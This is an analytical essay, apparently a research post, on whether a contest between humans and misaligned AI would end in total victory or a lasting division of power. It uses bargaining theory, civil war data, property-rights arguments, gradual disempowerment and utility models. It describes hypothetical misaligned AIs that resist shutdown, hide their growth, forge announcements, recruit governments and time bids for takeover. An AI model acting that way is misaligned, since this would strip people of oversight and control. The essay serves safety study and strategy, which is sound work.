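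Countries would differ in whether they resisted an AI or sided with it. A large power with its own AIs and nuclear weapons would have the means to fight and much to lose under an AI's rule, so Walt's reasoning suggests that it would resist. A poor or isolated government might expect little from a human victory and accept an offer of weapons or wealth, as many of the Aztecs' subjects did when they joined Cortés. Such a government could also give the AI territory where nobody would try to shut it down, which the AI would otherwise lack.

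A cascade would have to pass from one of these groups to the next, and a gap could stop it, as one stopped the riot. An AI might win over a small country and a few corrupt officials, but no large power and no other company's AI. It would then have a base but not a majority. Whether it could keep that base would depend on how hard others were willing to fight to take it.

### Whether people could start a cascade of their own

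People would begin with an advantage because they would hold nearly all the power and everyone would expect them to keep it. In the model, a rebellion that starts with 10% of the power fails because no undecided party thinks it worth joining. People would therefore mainly need to keep others from believing they were losing, rather than win many supporters at the start.

Past coups suggest how governments could convince people that they will defeat an AI attempting a takeover. Several governments could announce together, within hours, that they were acting against the AI, with the heads of the armed forces and the largest AI companies beside them. They could also publicly shut down one of the AI's main data centres. During a coup attempt in 2019, Venezuelan president Maduro waited about 12 hours to appear on television, and Singh thought this made him look weak. A government that kept a suspected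 takeover secret to avoid panic might make the same mistake, because every official who knew about it would wonder what the others were doing.

An announcement of victory would have to be believable. An AI that could forge video and voices could announce its own victory, or a general's surrender, on every channel at once. Governments could prepare by agreeing in advance on how to confirm that a message is real, and by keeping some means of communication that no AI controls. They would also have to avoid making false claims that others could check. The German plotters in 1944 lost support when their claims turned out to be false.

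The speed of AIs is a harder problem. Coups take hours partly because people take hours to hear the news and choose a side. AIs could exchange messages and commit to a side in minutes, before most officials knew anything was wrong. People could not rely on persuading AIs during the crisis, so they would need enough AIs already on their side. Having these AIs would also raise the share of power that could never join a cascade against people. If that share were above one half, beliefs about who will win could not be enough to defeat them.

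To win over undecided AIs, people would have to offer them something better than the rebel did. If people were going to delete every AI that had listened to a plot, an AI that had done so would gain nothing by changing sides, however likely a human victory was. A promise to spare or reward those that came forward early would give them a reason to defect, and the first defections would lead others to expect more defections. As with rewards for exposing a plot, this would work only if AIs trusted people to keep the promise.

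## Whether a standoff or a division of power could last

Suppose an AI wins over one small country but gains no more support, and other governments don't think removing it is worth a war. Whether this standoff counts against the all-or-nothing claim depends on how long it would last.

### How a bargain can fail when both sides want it

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some way of dividing it would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. One answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to.

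Suppose people and an AI are contesting a prize worth 1, and a war would destroy 20% of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning today, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, so both prefer any deal that gives people between 40% and 60% of the prize. But the AI is growing, and next year people will have only a 10% chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth just 0.08 to them, so the AI could cut their share to slightly more than 8% and they would still be better off accepting. If people foresee this, they do better by fighting now, unless the AI can bind itself to the original deal.

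The AI could offer to pay people in advance, but it can't hand over more this year than the prize yields this year. Let *y* be this year's part of the total value and *c* the fraction that a war would destroy. Even the largest possible payment won't prevent a war if

chance of winning now × (1 − *c*) > *y* + (1 − *y*) × chance of winning next year × (1 − *c*)

If *y* is 0.05, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is about 0.13, so people should fight. If their chance of winning were going to fall only from 50% to 48%, the right side would be about 0.41, so they should keep the peace for another year.

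*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that several kinds of war all happen because power shifts so far and so fast that the side gaining it cannot compensate the side losing it. A fast takeoff makes this more likely, because if the balance of power moves as far in a month as it otherwise would in a year, the AI has only a month's output to compensate humans with.

A concession can also shift the balance of power. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938, when the disputed territory affected how strong each side would be afterwards. If people gave an AI a country with chip factories to keep the peace, they would be in a weaker position when it made its next demand.

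Deals are also fragile when attacking first is a great advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. If the side that struck first in our example won 80% of the time, each side could expect 64% of the prize from a surprise attack, and no division can give both sides that much.

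Repeated dealings don't help the gunslingers, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. The same problem applies to the proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to keep the peace through a long series of small trades. The prospect of losing future trade is a weak deterrent to an AI that could eliminate its trading partner in one attack and take everything. Fearon doubts, however, that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out any deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not think war was inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed.

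A standoff can become too expensive to maintain. Powell notes that a state may prefer war if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If people and the AI divided the prize equally but each spent 15% of the total on guarding against the other, each would keep 35%, less than the 40% each could expect from fighting.

Fearon argues that some military technologies make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, without helping the attacker in particular. Leaders who care mainly about survival will then find war more frightening and accept a wider range of deals. Expecting a contest with an AI to be all-or-nothing could therefore help to prevent one. That expectation would have less effect on an AI that cared only about its average expected gain.

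### Which side would be growing

If the AI is the growing side, people have reason to attack its base early, just as rival states might sabotage an AI project before it matures. They might still wait too long, since an AI that seems content with one small country is easy to tolerate. An AI that understood the commitment problem would try to hide how fast it was growing.

But people could be the side gaining power. An AI confined to one country might have few chips, while its opponents could build better AIs every few months. The AI would then have to fight soon or accept a deal offered by people, who might break it once they were stronger.

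*Tales of Takeover in CCF-World*, a 2023 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a government or company offering an amnesty to any misaligned AI that turns itself in. An AI that wants paperclips would get a million of them, and one that just wants to enjoy itself would get a data centre with free electricity. Kokotajlo, whom Alexander consulted, worried more about whether people would cooperate than whether the AIs would. AIs have no legal rights, and a frightened public might not let a misaligned AI keep its data centre. An AI that expected people to break the deal would stay hidden.

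The growing side can make its promise more believable by slowing its growth or by leaving the other side in control of something it needs. For example, an AI might accept limits on its chips and allow inspections to verify them, or it might let people keep the only factories that make its spare parts. Either step would require the AI to give up real power, and people would have to be sure that it wasn't secretly building its own factories.

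### How civil wars have ended

Civil wars are a useful comparison because they set two armed sides against each other, often with no outside power strong enough to enforce a deal. Joakim Kreutz's *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace*, a 2015 briefing paper for the German research institute IDOS, uses data from Uppsala University on 357 occasions between 1946 and 2012 when fighting between a government and rebels ended.

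| How the fighting ended | Number | Share | Still at peace after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military victory | 124 | 35% | 61% |
| Peace agreement | 42 | 12% | 48% |
| Ceasefire | 45 | 13% | 47% |
| No clear outcome | 146 | 41% | 31% |

Nearly two thirds of the endings had no winner, so a contest for control of a country does not have to end in total victory or defeat. But few of the inconclusive endings lasted. When fighting died down without a formal end, it resumed within ten years in about 70% of cases. Renewed fighting does not mean that either side will win, though. In Myanmar, several conflicts faded for a few years and then escalated again, with no settlement in between.

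Victories came after about six months of fighting on average, and peace agreements after almost five years. Only nine victories ended conflicts that had lasted five years or more. This suggests that a side that can win usually does so early, and that a war still undecided after several years will probably end without a winner. Victory also does less to secure peace than the table suggests, because wars that end in victory are usually shorter and so leave less destruction.

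The conflicts classed as having no clear outcome are a mixed group. Kreutz's *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (2021) explains that most are classed this way because battle deaths fell below 25 in a year. The rebels may have been nearly beaten, or they may have been reorganising, fighting among themselves or trying peaceful methods. Some of these apparent standoffs were therefore close to government victories.

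Civil war settlements often need a guarantor because of the commitment problem. Rebels who hand in their weapons become weaker at once, and then have little but the government's word to protect them. Peacekeepers can enforce the settlement, whereas the gunslingers in Fearon's example have no one to enforce an agreement between them.

The evidence that peacekeepers help prevent renewed fighting is suggestive but mixed. In one statistical model in the appendix to Kreutz (2010), *How and When Armed Conflicts End*, the yearly odds of renewed fighting after agreements backed by peacekeepers were about a third of those after conflicts with no clear outcome, though the result was only weakly significant. In another model, the odds after agreements without peacekeepers were almost twice those of the comparison group, but that group also included government victories, after which fighting seldom resumed.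 Caplan (2017), *Why Peace endures*, lists several studies that found that UN peacekeepers reduce the risk of another war and others that found little effect.

A peace between people and an AI would be harder to guarantee. A guarantor must be able to punish both sides, and no existing army or institution could be sure of punishing a superintelligence. Disarmament would also be harder to check. The IDOS paper finds that sending fighters home is the most reliable single measure, although one in five conflicts still resumes within ten years. Observers can watch soldiers leave their barracks, but an AI could delete a million copies of itself, hide one, and restore the rest as soon as it had the chips.

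The largest difference between rebels and AI is that rebels rarely become ten times stronger in a year. Civil wars show that two sides can share a country for a long time when neither is pulling ahead, but they are a poor guide to what happens when one side grows that fast.

### Why the stronger side might leave something

Native Americans lost their wars with European settlers but still have some land and rights, so their defeat has remained partial. Alexander gives three reasons why the settlers and their descendants didn't take everything, and asks whether each would protect people from misaligned AIs.

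- **Ethics.** Enough Europeans sympathised with Native Americans, or were squeamish about genocide, that settlers displaced most of them but did not kill them all. Misaligned AIs might have no such scruples.
- **The cost of finishing the job.** Native Americans could not win a war against the rest of the country, but they could do more damage than their remaining resources are worth. People could threaten AIs in the same way at first. Alexander expects this protection to disappear as AIs become smarter and more numerous and take over the economy and perhaps the armed forces.
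- **The self-interest of other groups.** If the US government took away Native Americans' rights, other minorities and poor people might fear that they were next, so they all have reason to defend rules that protect everyone. AIs might defend people's rights for the same reason. But humans could be so obviously different that AIs would agree to exclude them without any AI feeling threatened.

Alexander calls the last of these the wild card, and there are historical precedents for both possibilities. The French fought beside Native Americans against the British, but at other times Europeans allied with one another and enslaved or killed Native people.

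Whether a division of power could last depends heavily on how many different goals the AIs have. If every copy of a company's model wants the same thing, the copies could act together like a single country and make treaties with other models. They would need no laws to protect individuals or minorities, so people would have no such laws to rely on. If each copy had its own goals, many AIs would want legal protection, and people would have more potential allies.

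In 2023, Kokotajlo considered a future in which misaligned AIs control most of the economy but find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy, under laws that also protect people. He put the chance of "something like this working" at about 5%. This was one forecaster's guess, and it didn't cover every partial outcome, such as one in which people keep some territory under a treaty between AI factions.

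### Whether AIs would fear being next

The fear of being next is central to Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts, which would give them something to lose if property became insecure. Barnett's comparison with pensions relies on the same fear, but Assadi examines when it would protect people. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that AIs will want to hire people, who could live entirely on income from land and shares.

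Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take all of that property and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks abolished most private property after the Russian Revolution, industrial output fell by 80%, though a civil war was also under way.

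In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Daniel Filan objected that AIs could rob only those who do no useful work, which would include humans but not threaten any AI that still had a job. Assadi answered that AIs that are useful today will eventually become obsolete as better ones arrive, but will still own what they have saved. They would then be in the same position as the humans, so they have reason to oppose a rule that the useless lose everything.

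Filan then imagined that the best AIs did 60% of all work and knew that nothing would ever surpass them. Assadi replied that weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if they saw people being robbed. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi thought computers were easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers and leave nothing worth taking.

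How much AIs would have to fear setting a precedent before they left people's property alone depends on how much people own. Suppose a group of AIs owns 50% of everything, people own 10%, and the AIs' property is currently safe. If the AIs take what people have, they will own 60%, so taking it is a mistake only if the precedent gives them more than a 17% chance of losing it all. If people own just 1%, a 2% chance is enough to deter the AIs, so by this argument people would be safer the less they owned.

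Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI surpasses everyone, if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rules, or if they can easily agree on property rights for AIs alone. He also thinks the argument is stronger the slower takeoff is. For comparison, he cites the British colonisation of Tasmania, where a much more powerful society suddenly met an isolated one and took everything. His opposite example is a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is safe from Amazon because both belong to the same economy and legal system.

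Assadi personally put a 5% to 10% chance on AIs rapidly improving their own software without new chips. METR's evidence from late 2026 that AI is already speeding up AI research is some reason to think that estimate is too low.

In a later AXRP interview, Filan described the argument to Lifland, who said "There are limits to intelligence" and asked why AIs would always expect better ones to replace them. Filan thought reaching those limits might take ages. Lifland replied that in a fast takeoff, one actor or a few might gain the power to decide the future at a single moment. Many AIs might exist afterwards, but their actions would follow from that decision. He had been imagining one to ten AIs, and he acknowledged that a slower takeoff was plausible.

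If AIs knew which generation would be the last, property rights could be undermined long before that generation arrived. The last generation would have no successors to fear, so it could safely rob everyone else. The generation before it would expect to be robbed however well it behaved, so it would gain nothing by setting a good example. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first. Assadi's argument therefore works best if AIs don't know which generation will be the last. He suggests that changes in fashion and in how companies work might keep making AIs obsolete even after technology stopped improving, though he calls this very speculative.

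Even a rule that benefits the stronger side may not protect the weaker one, because the stronger side may break it anyway. Assadi argues that the United States made a damaging mistake in the 1830s when it broke its treaties with the Cherokees and forced them off their land, because other tribes then found it harder to trust American offers.

### A settlement between three AIs

Steven Veld's scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, describes a division of power that relies on a new enforcer instead of respect for property. It makes two main changes to *AI 2027*: the race between American companies is close, and the misaligned Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. Alliances then form quickly in late 2027:

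1. In October, Agent-4 joins forces with China's leading AI, which becomes Deep-2. The two American rivals of Agent-4's developer, OpenBrain, merge and adopt the aligned Elara-3 as their main model.
2. In early November, the US government makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to the merged company. China has by then shut Agent-4 down too, so it looks for hosts elsewhere.
3. Later that month, the United States offers other countries access to Elara-3 if they accept inspections. Its closest allies agree, but more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using Agent-4.
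4. In December, Iran attacks an American company's data centre. The United States retaliates but doesn't escalate further, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 lose hope of provoking a world war and offer Elara-3 a deal.

Deep-2 gets half of space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 manages people's share for the United States and its allies.

The commitment problem explains why the misaligned AIs want to settle. Their chance of taking over is only 10%, and it will soon fall because the United States has far more computing power for improving Elara-3. Elara-3's reasons for giving them three quarters of space are less obvious, since it would probably win a war. According to Veld, Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller share to a risk of losing everything. A government more willing to gamble might have refused. In comments published with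 the scenario, Kokotajlo calls the course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and says that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have followed.

Neither side can simply trust the other to keep the deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could trust each other earlier because neither could seize power alone. But Elara-3 may soon be able to defeat them both, and they have a smaller chance of gaining a decisive weapon first. For the first few months, governments therefore shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and impose mass surveillance, which badly damages the economy. Meanwhile, the three AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. By the end of 2028, it runs on most of the world's AI chips.

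Consensus-1 can stop anyone from challenging the settlement, so it fills the role of the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers needed and is close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The scenario combines a single dominant power with a partial outcome for people, because that power's job is to protect several parties' shares.

The arrangement protects only the parties whose AIs helped design it. The public treaty contains nothing about dividing space, and most world leaders wrongly believe that Consensus-1 will look after their interests. Deep-2 and Agent-4 betray the Chinese government, which later falls along with other authoritarian regimes. People's share therefore depends on Elara-3 being aligned, and Veld admits being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures team.

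Veld considers it just as plausible that the deal would collapse and lead to a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many countries, but ran into problems with both. Veld admits that this could reflect a lack of imagination, but the commitment problem is also a reason to expect such difficulties when the balance of power can change completely within months.

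## Losing control slowly and without a fight

In Veld's scenario, the AIs bargain because each of them could fight. People could also lose control without a fight, by handing over decisions one at a time because AI decides better or more cheaply. This could take decades and still leave people with as little control as a conquest would. The all-or-nothing claim doesn't cover slow handovers, but they raise the similar question of whether a slow loss of control would stop partway.

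### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, it argues, is that none of these systems can run without people. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs secret police who will cooperate. Ideologies need living followers to spread them, so the most destructive ones tend to die out.

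AI could end this dependence in all three areas. A strike by lorry drivers shows how:

- **Economy.** Today, shops run short within days, so employers have to negotiate. Once lorries drive themselves, a strike by former drivers stops nothing.
- **State.** Today, the government wants the drivers' taxes and votes, and the police it might send against them have relatives on the picket line. Later, it gets its revenue from the freight company's profits and can clear a blockade with drones.
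- **Culture.** Today, the drivers can win sympathy through journalists, neighbours and friends. Later, most people hear about the protest from AI assistants and AI-written news, which the freight company can pay to influence.

Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Drivers with jobs could have pressed for a law requiring human drivers, and a sympathetic public could have voted for it. Even a remedy can make people more dependent. If the government taxes the freight company and pays the drivers an income, they may live well, but they will depend on a government that no longer needs them.

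Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs its citizens' work.

In this account, people can lose control without any AI plotting against them. They might even grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards zero, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Delegation alone would not make either outcome permanent. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people must also have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

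### Damage that builds up until something breaks

A slow process can also end suddenly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources, that causes human extinction or irreversible decline. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

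Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed trust, and hackers can get in through household appliances. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggling at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

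A healthier society might have survived the same attack. Until the blackout, people could still have repaired most of the damage, but afterwards they may be unable to recover. The accumulative path is therefore all-or-nothing at its end, even though it takes years.

The claim that nobody could recover is the weakest part of the argument. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but the world recovered from it. Interconnection also lets regions that still function help those that don't.

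A collapse would not necessarily put AI in charge either, since AIs need electricity too. People would lose control in the sense Chin and colleagues prefer, the ability to set and achieve goals, without anyone having taken it from them.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, link decisive failures to "going out with a bang" and accumulative failures to "going out with a whimper", phrases from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The second phrase suits Kulveit's account better than Kasirzadeh's, in which gradual failure ends in sudden collapse. Grey and Segerie add that weaknesses also build up before a decisive failure. Their small-scale example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and share prices fell by about a trillion dollars within minutes. People then intervened and restored order, so the collapse was sudden but not irreversible.

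### Whether owners and voters would correct course

Tom Davidson doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some of them would still own the companies, the land and the computers. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to these owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax anything they earned above that. The owners' spending would still shape what companies make and which films and ideas succeed.

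Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a future where developers solve alignment but every human still loses power is about 10 times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

If he is right, *h*, the share of control that people hold, is misleading because it combines everyone's control into one number. If a dozen people ruled the world through obedient AIs, *h* would stay close to 1, but the lorry drivers would have no more say than under a misaligned AI.

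Ownership may also protect people less than Davidson expects. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument about the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The case shows that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power, but the aristocrats lost theirs to other people, so it doesn't show that humans could lose power altogether.

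A slow process should give people time to react, and Davidson thinks they could respond much better once the problems became visible. But people might not recognise the problems. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that accumulating harm may never produce a single event that reveals the whole process. People may also become less able to respond. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), each time institutions bypass human judgement, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge an AI's decisions. They could keep their votes and official titles but have little influence.

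Many opportunities add up to a good chance of success only if they don't get worse too quickly. If voters have a 20% chance of correcting course at each of ten elections, the chance that they never do is 11%. If their chance starts at 20% but halves at each election, the chance that they never do is 65%, and almost all of their chance of success comes from the first few elections. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to revenue, arguing that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

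### Whether honest AI advisers would be enough

Davidson's other main argument is that leaders with well-aligned AIs could ask them where events were heading. A president or chief executive whose AI adviser predicted that they would lose all their power would have strong reason to change direction. Only a few countries and companies would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

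Kulveit responds to a related proposal, that everyone should have a personal AI representative, in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Companies and governments would have AIs too, and usually better ones. A person who sues a large company today may face more expensive lawyers, but can sometimes outwit them because both sides rely on human brains. Someone with a cheap AI assistant would have less chance against a company using the best model available. The company's AIs could also work towards one goal, while millions of personal AIs would have to reconcile their users' different goals. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help, but argues that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering them.

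This reply is strong for ordinary citizens but weaker against Davidson's point about leaders, who would have the best AIs themselves. Their problem would be competition: an adviser might tell a chief executive that every company would be better off if they all slowed down, but that any company that slowed down alone would fail.

Davidson also sets out the strongest opposing case he can, and finds it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Everyone can still get honest advice, but most people stop wanting it, and customers increasingly choose AIs that flatter them and play down distant dangers. To justify what they are doing, people come to believe that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good a use of resources as any other. Those who disagree use AI less and start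 fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

This scenario requires AIs that are aligned enough not to seize power but misaligned enough to keep failing people for years. Davidson doubts that this middle state would last, because millions of superintelligent AIs would be working on alignment throughout. If they were fairly well aligned, they would probably fix the remaining faults, and if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. This argument implies that even a gradual loss of control tends towards one extreme or the other. Davidson allows for exceptions, such as developers who know how to make AIs truthful but choose not to.

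### The missing resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in an August paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, that these accounts leave out people who fight back. Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, job losses weaken politics and weak politics allows more job losses, but nothing counteracts this cycle. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise.

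Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier protesters did. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it.

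Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superintelligence changes society enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence, and might even prevent anyone from building one. For example, a frightened public could elect a government that shut down the largest data centres.

The criticism is fair as far as prediction goes. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, regulation and new cultural norms, but mainly as things people ought to try rather than things they are likely to do anyway. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. The paper says the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a revolt that fails can strengthen the order it opposes. It also accepts that people could still lose control permanently, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios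 for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

Whether a revolt succeeds could depend on when it happens. Strikes work best while employers need workers, and uprisings often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest, so a revolt with a good chance early on might be hopeless 20 years later. A serious revolt would also turn the quiet handover into an open struggle. At first the struggle would be mostly between people, so it could end in compromise, as some civil wars have.

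### Whether islands of human control could last

Jedlička expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong protections for workers, China's government keeps tight control of the technology, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Some countries might therefore keep people in charge long after others had stopped trying. Within one country, people might keep control of courts, schools and care for the elderly while AIs ran finance and industry. Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. For instance, a town that didn't understand the AI running its power grid might still be able to keep the lights on and replace the AI if it failed.

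Competition could weaken human control even in places that try to preserve it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. Companies also have more reason to evade restrictions that cost them more.

How much ground a cautious country would lose depends on whether human control costs something once or every year. Imagine two blocs with equal economies, one of which lets AIs run everything while the other keeps people in charge. If the cautious bloc grows by 25% a year and its rival by 30%, then after *t* years

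cautious bloc's output ÷ rival's output = (1.25 / 1.30)^*t*

The table shows the cautious bloc's share of their combined output.

| Cost of keeping people in charge | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of output, lost once | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Growth of 29% a year instead of 30% | 46% | 40% | 32% |
| Growth of 25% a year instead of 30% | 31% | 12% | 2% |

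Davidson gives a reason to expect that keeping control would cost little. An owner can let AIs run a business without any supervision and still keep the profits. Competition rewards handing over the management, but not obviously the ownership. But people who want to be sure that the AIs still serve them have to keep checking, and each new generation of AI may require new checks, so that cost would recur every year.

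A country can have a small share of the world economy and still control its own affairs. Many countries with far less than 2% of world output govern themselves today, partly because stronger countries would gain little by conquering them. A human-run country would need its AI-run neighbours to see as little gain in conquering it. Its schools and courts are under less direct pressure, since a slow court doesn't lose its cases to a faster one abroad, but the country must still be able to pay for them.

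An agreement among the major powers could remove the difference in growth by holding everyone to the same limits. Each member would then be tempted to cheat, because a country that automated in secret would pull ahead of the others. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

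## Limited and unlimited goals, and how much an AI would take

Whether an AI-run country would conquer a human-run neighbour depends partly on how much more resources would further its AIs' goals. Bostrom distinguishes satiable goals from resource-unbounded ones. A satiable goal, such as keeping a museum's paintings in good condition, can be almost fully achieved with limited resources. If the goal is resource-unbounded, such as making as many paperclips as possible, more resources keep helping without any practical limit.

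Simple utility functions make the difference precise. Let *x* be the AI's share of all resources, from 0 to 1, and let *u*(*x*) be the value the AI places on that share, with nothing worth 0 and everything worth 1:

- **Linear:** *u*(*x*) = *x*. The last 1% of resources is worth as much as the first.
- **Square-root:** *u*(*x*) = √*x*. More is always better, but the first 1% is worth a tenth of everything, while the last 1% adds only about 0.5%.
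- **Satiable:** *u*(*x*) = 1,000*x* until *x* reaches 0.1%, and 1 from then on.

The first two goals are both resource-unbounded, so an AI with either one would take everything if it had nothing to lose by doing so. But an AI with the first goal would accept very different risks to get everything than an AI with the second.

### A sure share or a gamble on everything

Suppose an AI can keep a share *s* for certain, or make a bid for power that wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The bid is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, so the AI makes it when

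*p* > *u*(*s*)

The table shows how likely success must be before each AI will bid.

| Share the AI already has | Linear | Square-root | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% | Never bids |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | Never bids |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | Never bids |

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) points out that an AI that values resources linearly and has an even chance of taking over the universe will accept no less than half of it in exchange for not trying. The AI might not believe such an offer, and if people did hand over half the universe, it might soon be strong enough to seize the rest. A square-root AI with the same chance would settle for a quarter, and the satiable one for 0.05%.

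The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and gather resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly beat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win, so it also has less motive to fight instead of cooperating.

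### One unsatisfied preference

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any realistic AI would be satiable. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another web page for their book, they point out that people want only so much oxygen. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people on land don't stockpile oxygen. The wish to make the world better has no such limit, so someone with both wants remains insatiable even with enough oxygen.

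An AI with many strange goals might be able to satisfy most of them with the output of one nuclear power station, but "all it takes is one not-perfectly-satisfied preference" for it to want everything else as well. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a modest goal can become unlimited in two ways. An AI that is never quite certain it has succeeded could use more resources to check, and an AI with something to protect could build defences against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. For example, an AI that only wanted one car to be red could keep checking its colour and guarding it against blue paint.

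This is a good argument about what an AI would prefer. To see what it implies about risk, suppose an AI gives 99% of the weight to a goal that 0.1% of resources satisfies completely, and 1% to a linear goal:

*u*(*x*) = 0.99 × min(*x* / 0.001, 1) + 0.01 × *x*

If the AI holds 1% of all resources, its utility is 0.99 + 0.0001 = 0.9901. Taking everything would raise this to 1, so the AI is unsatisfied, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. But it will try to take everything only if its chance of success is above 99.01%, whereas a purely linear AI with the same share would try at any chance above 1%. Their argument therefore shows how much an AI would take if there were no risk, but not how much risk it would accept to get more.

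Wanting more certainty or better defence also gives an AI with a limited goal little reason to take everything. An AI that is already 99.9% sure its car will stay red can gain at most 0.1 percentage points of certainty by using the whole universe to guard it. If a failed attempt to seize the universe would lose it the car, it should try only when its chance of success is above 99.9%. Defending against aliens who may never come is also a poor reason to start a war with humans.

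The result depends on the weights, which nobody knows for a real AI. If the two goals had equal weight, the AI with 1% of resources would bid at 50.5%. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, an AI with more goals is more likely to have at least one that is unlimited, but the number of goals doesn't determine how much weight the unlimited ones have.

### When taking everything is nearly safe

A decisive strategic advantage removes most of this protection. If an AI's chance of winning is 99.9%, the linear, square-root and mixed AIs with a 1% share will all bid. The mixed AI would gain less than 1% in utility, but it would risk even less. Only the purely satiable AI would leave things as they are. Differences between goals therefore matter most while an AI is strong enough to threaten people but still has a real chance of losing.

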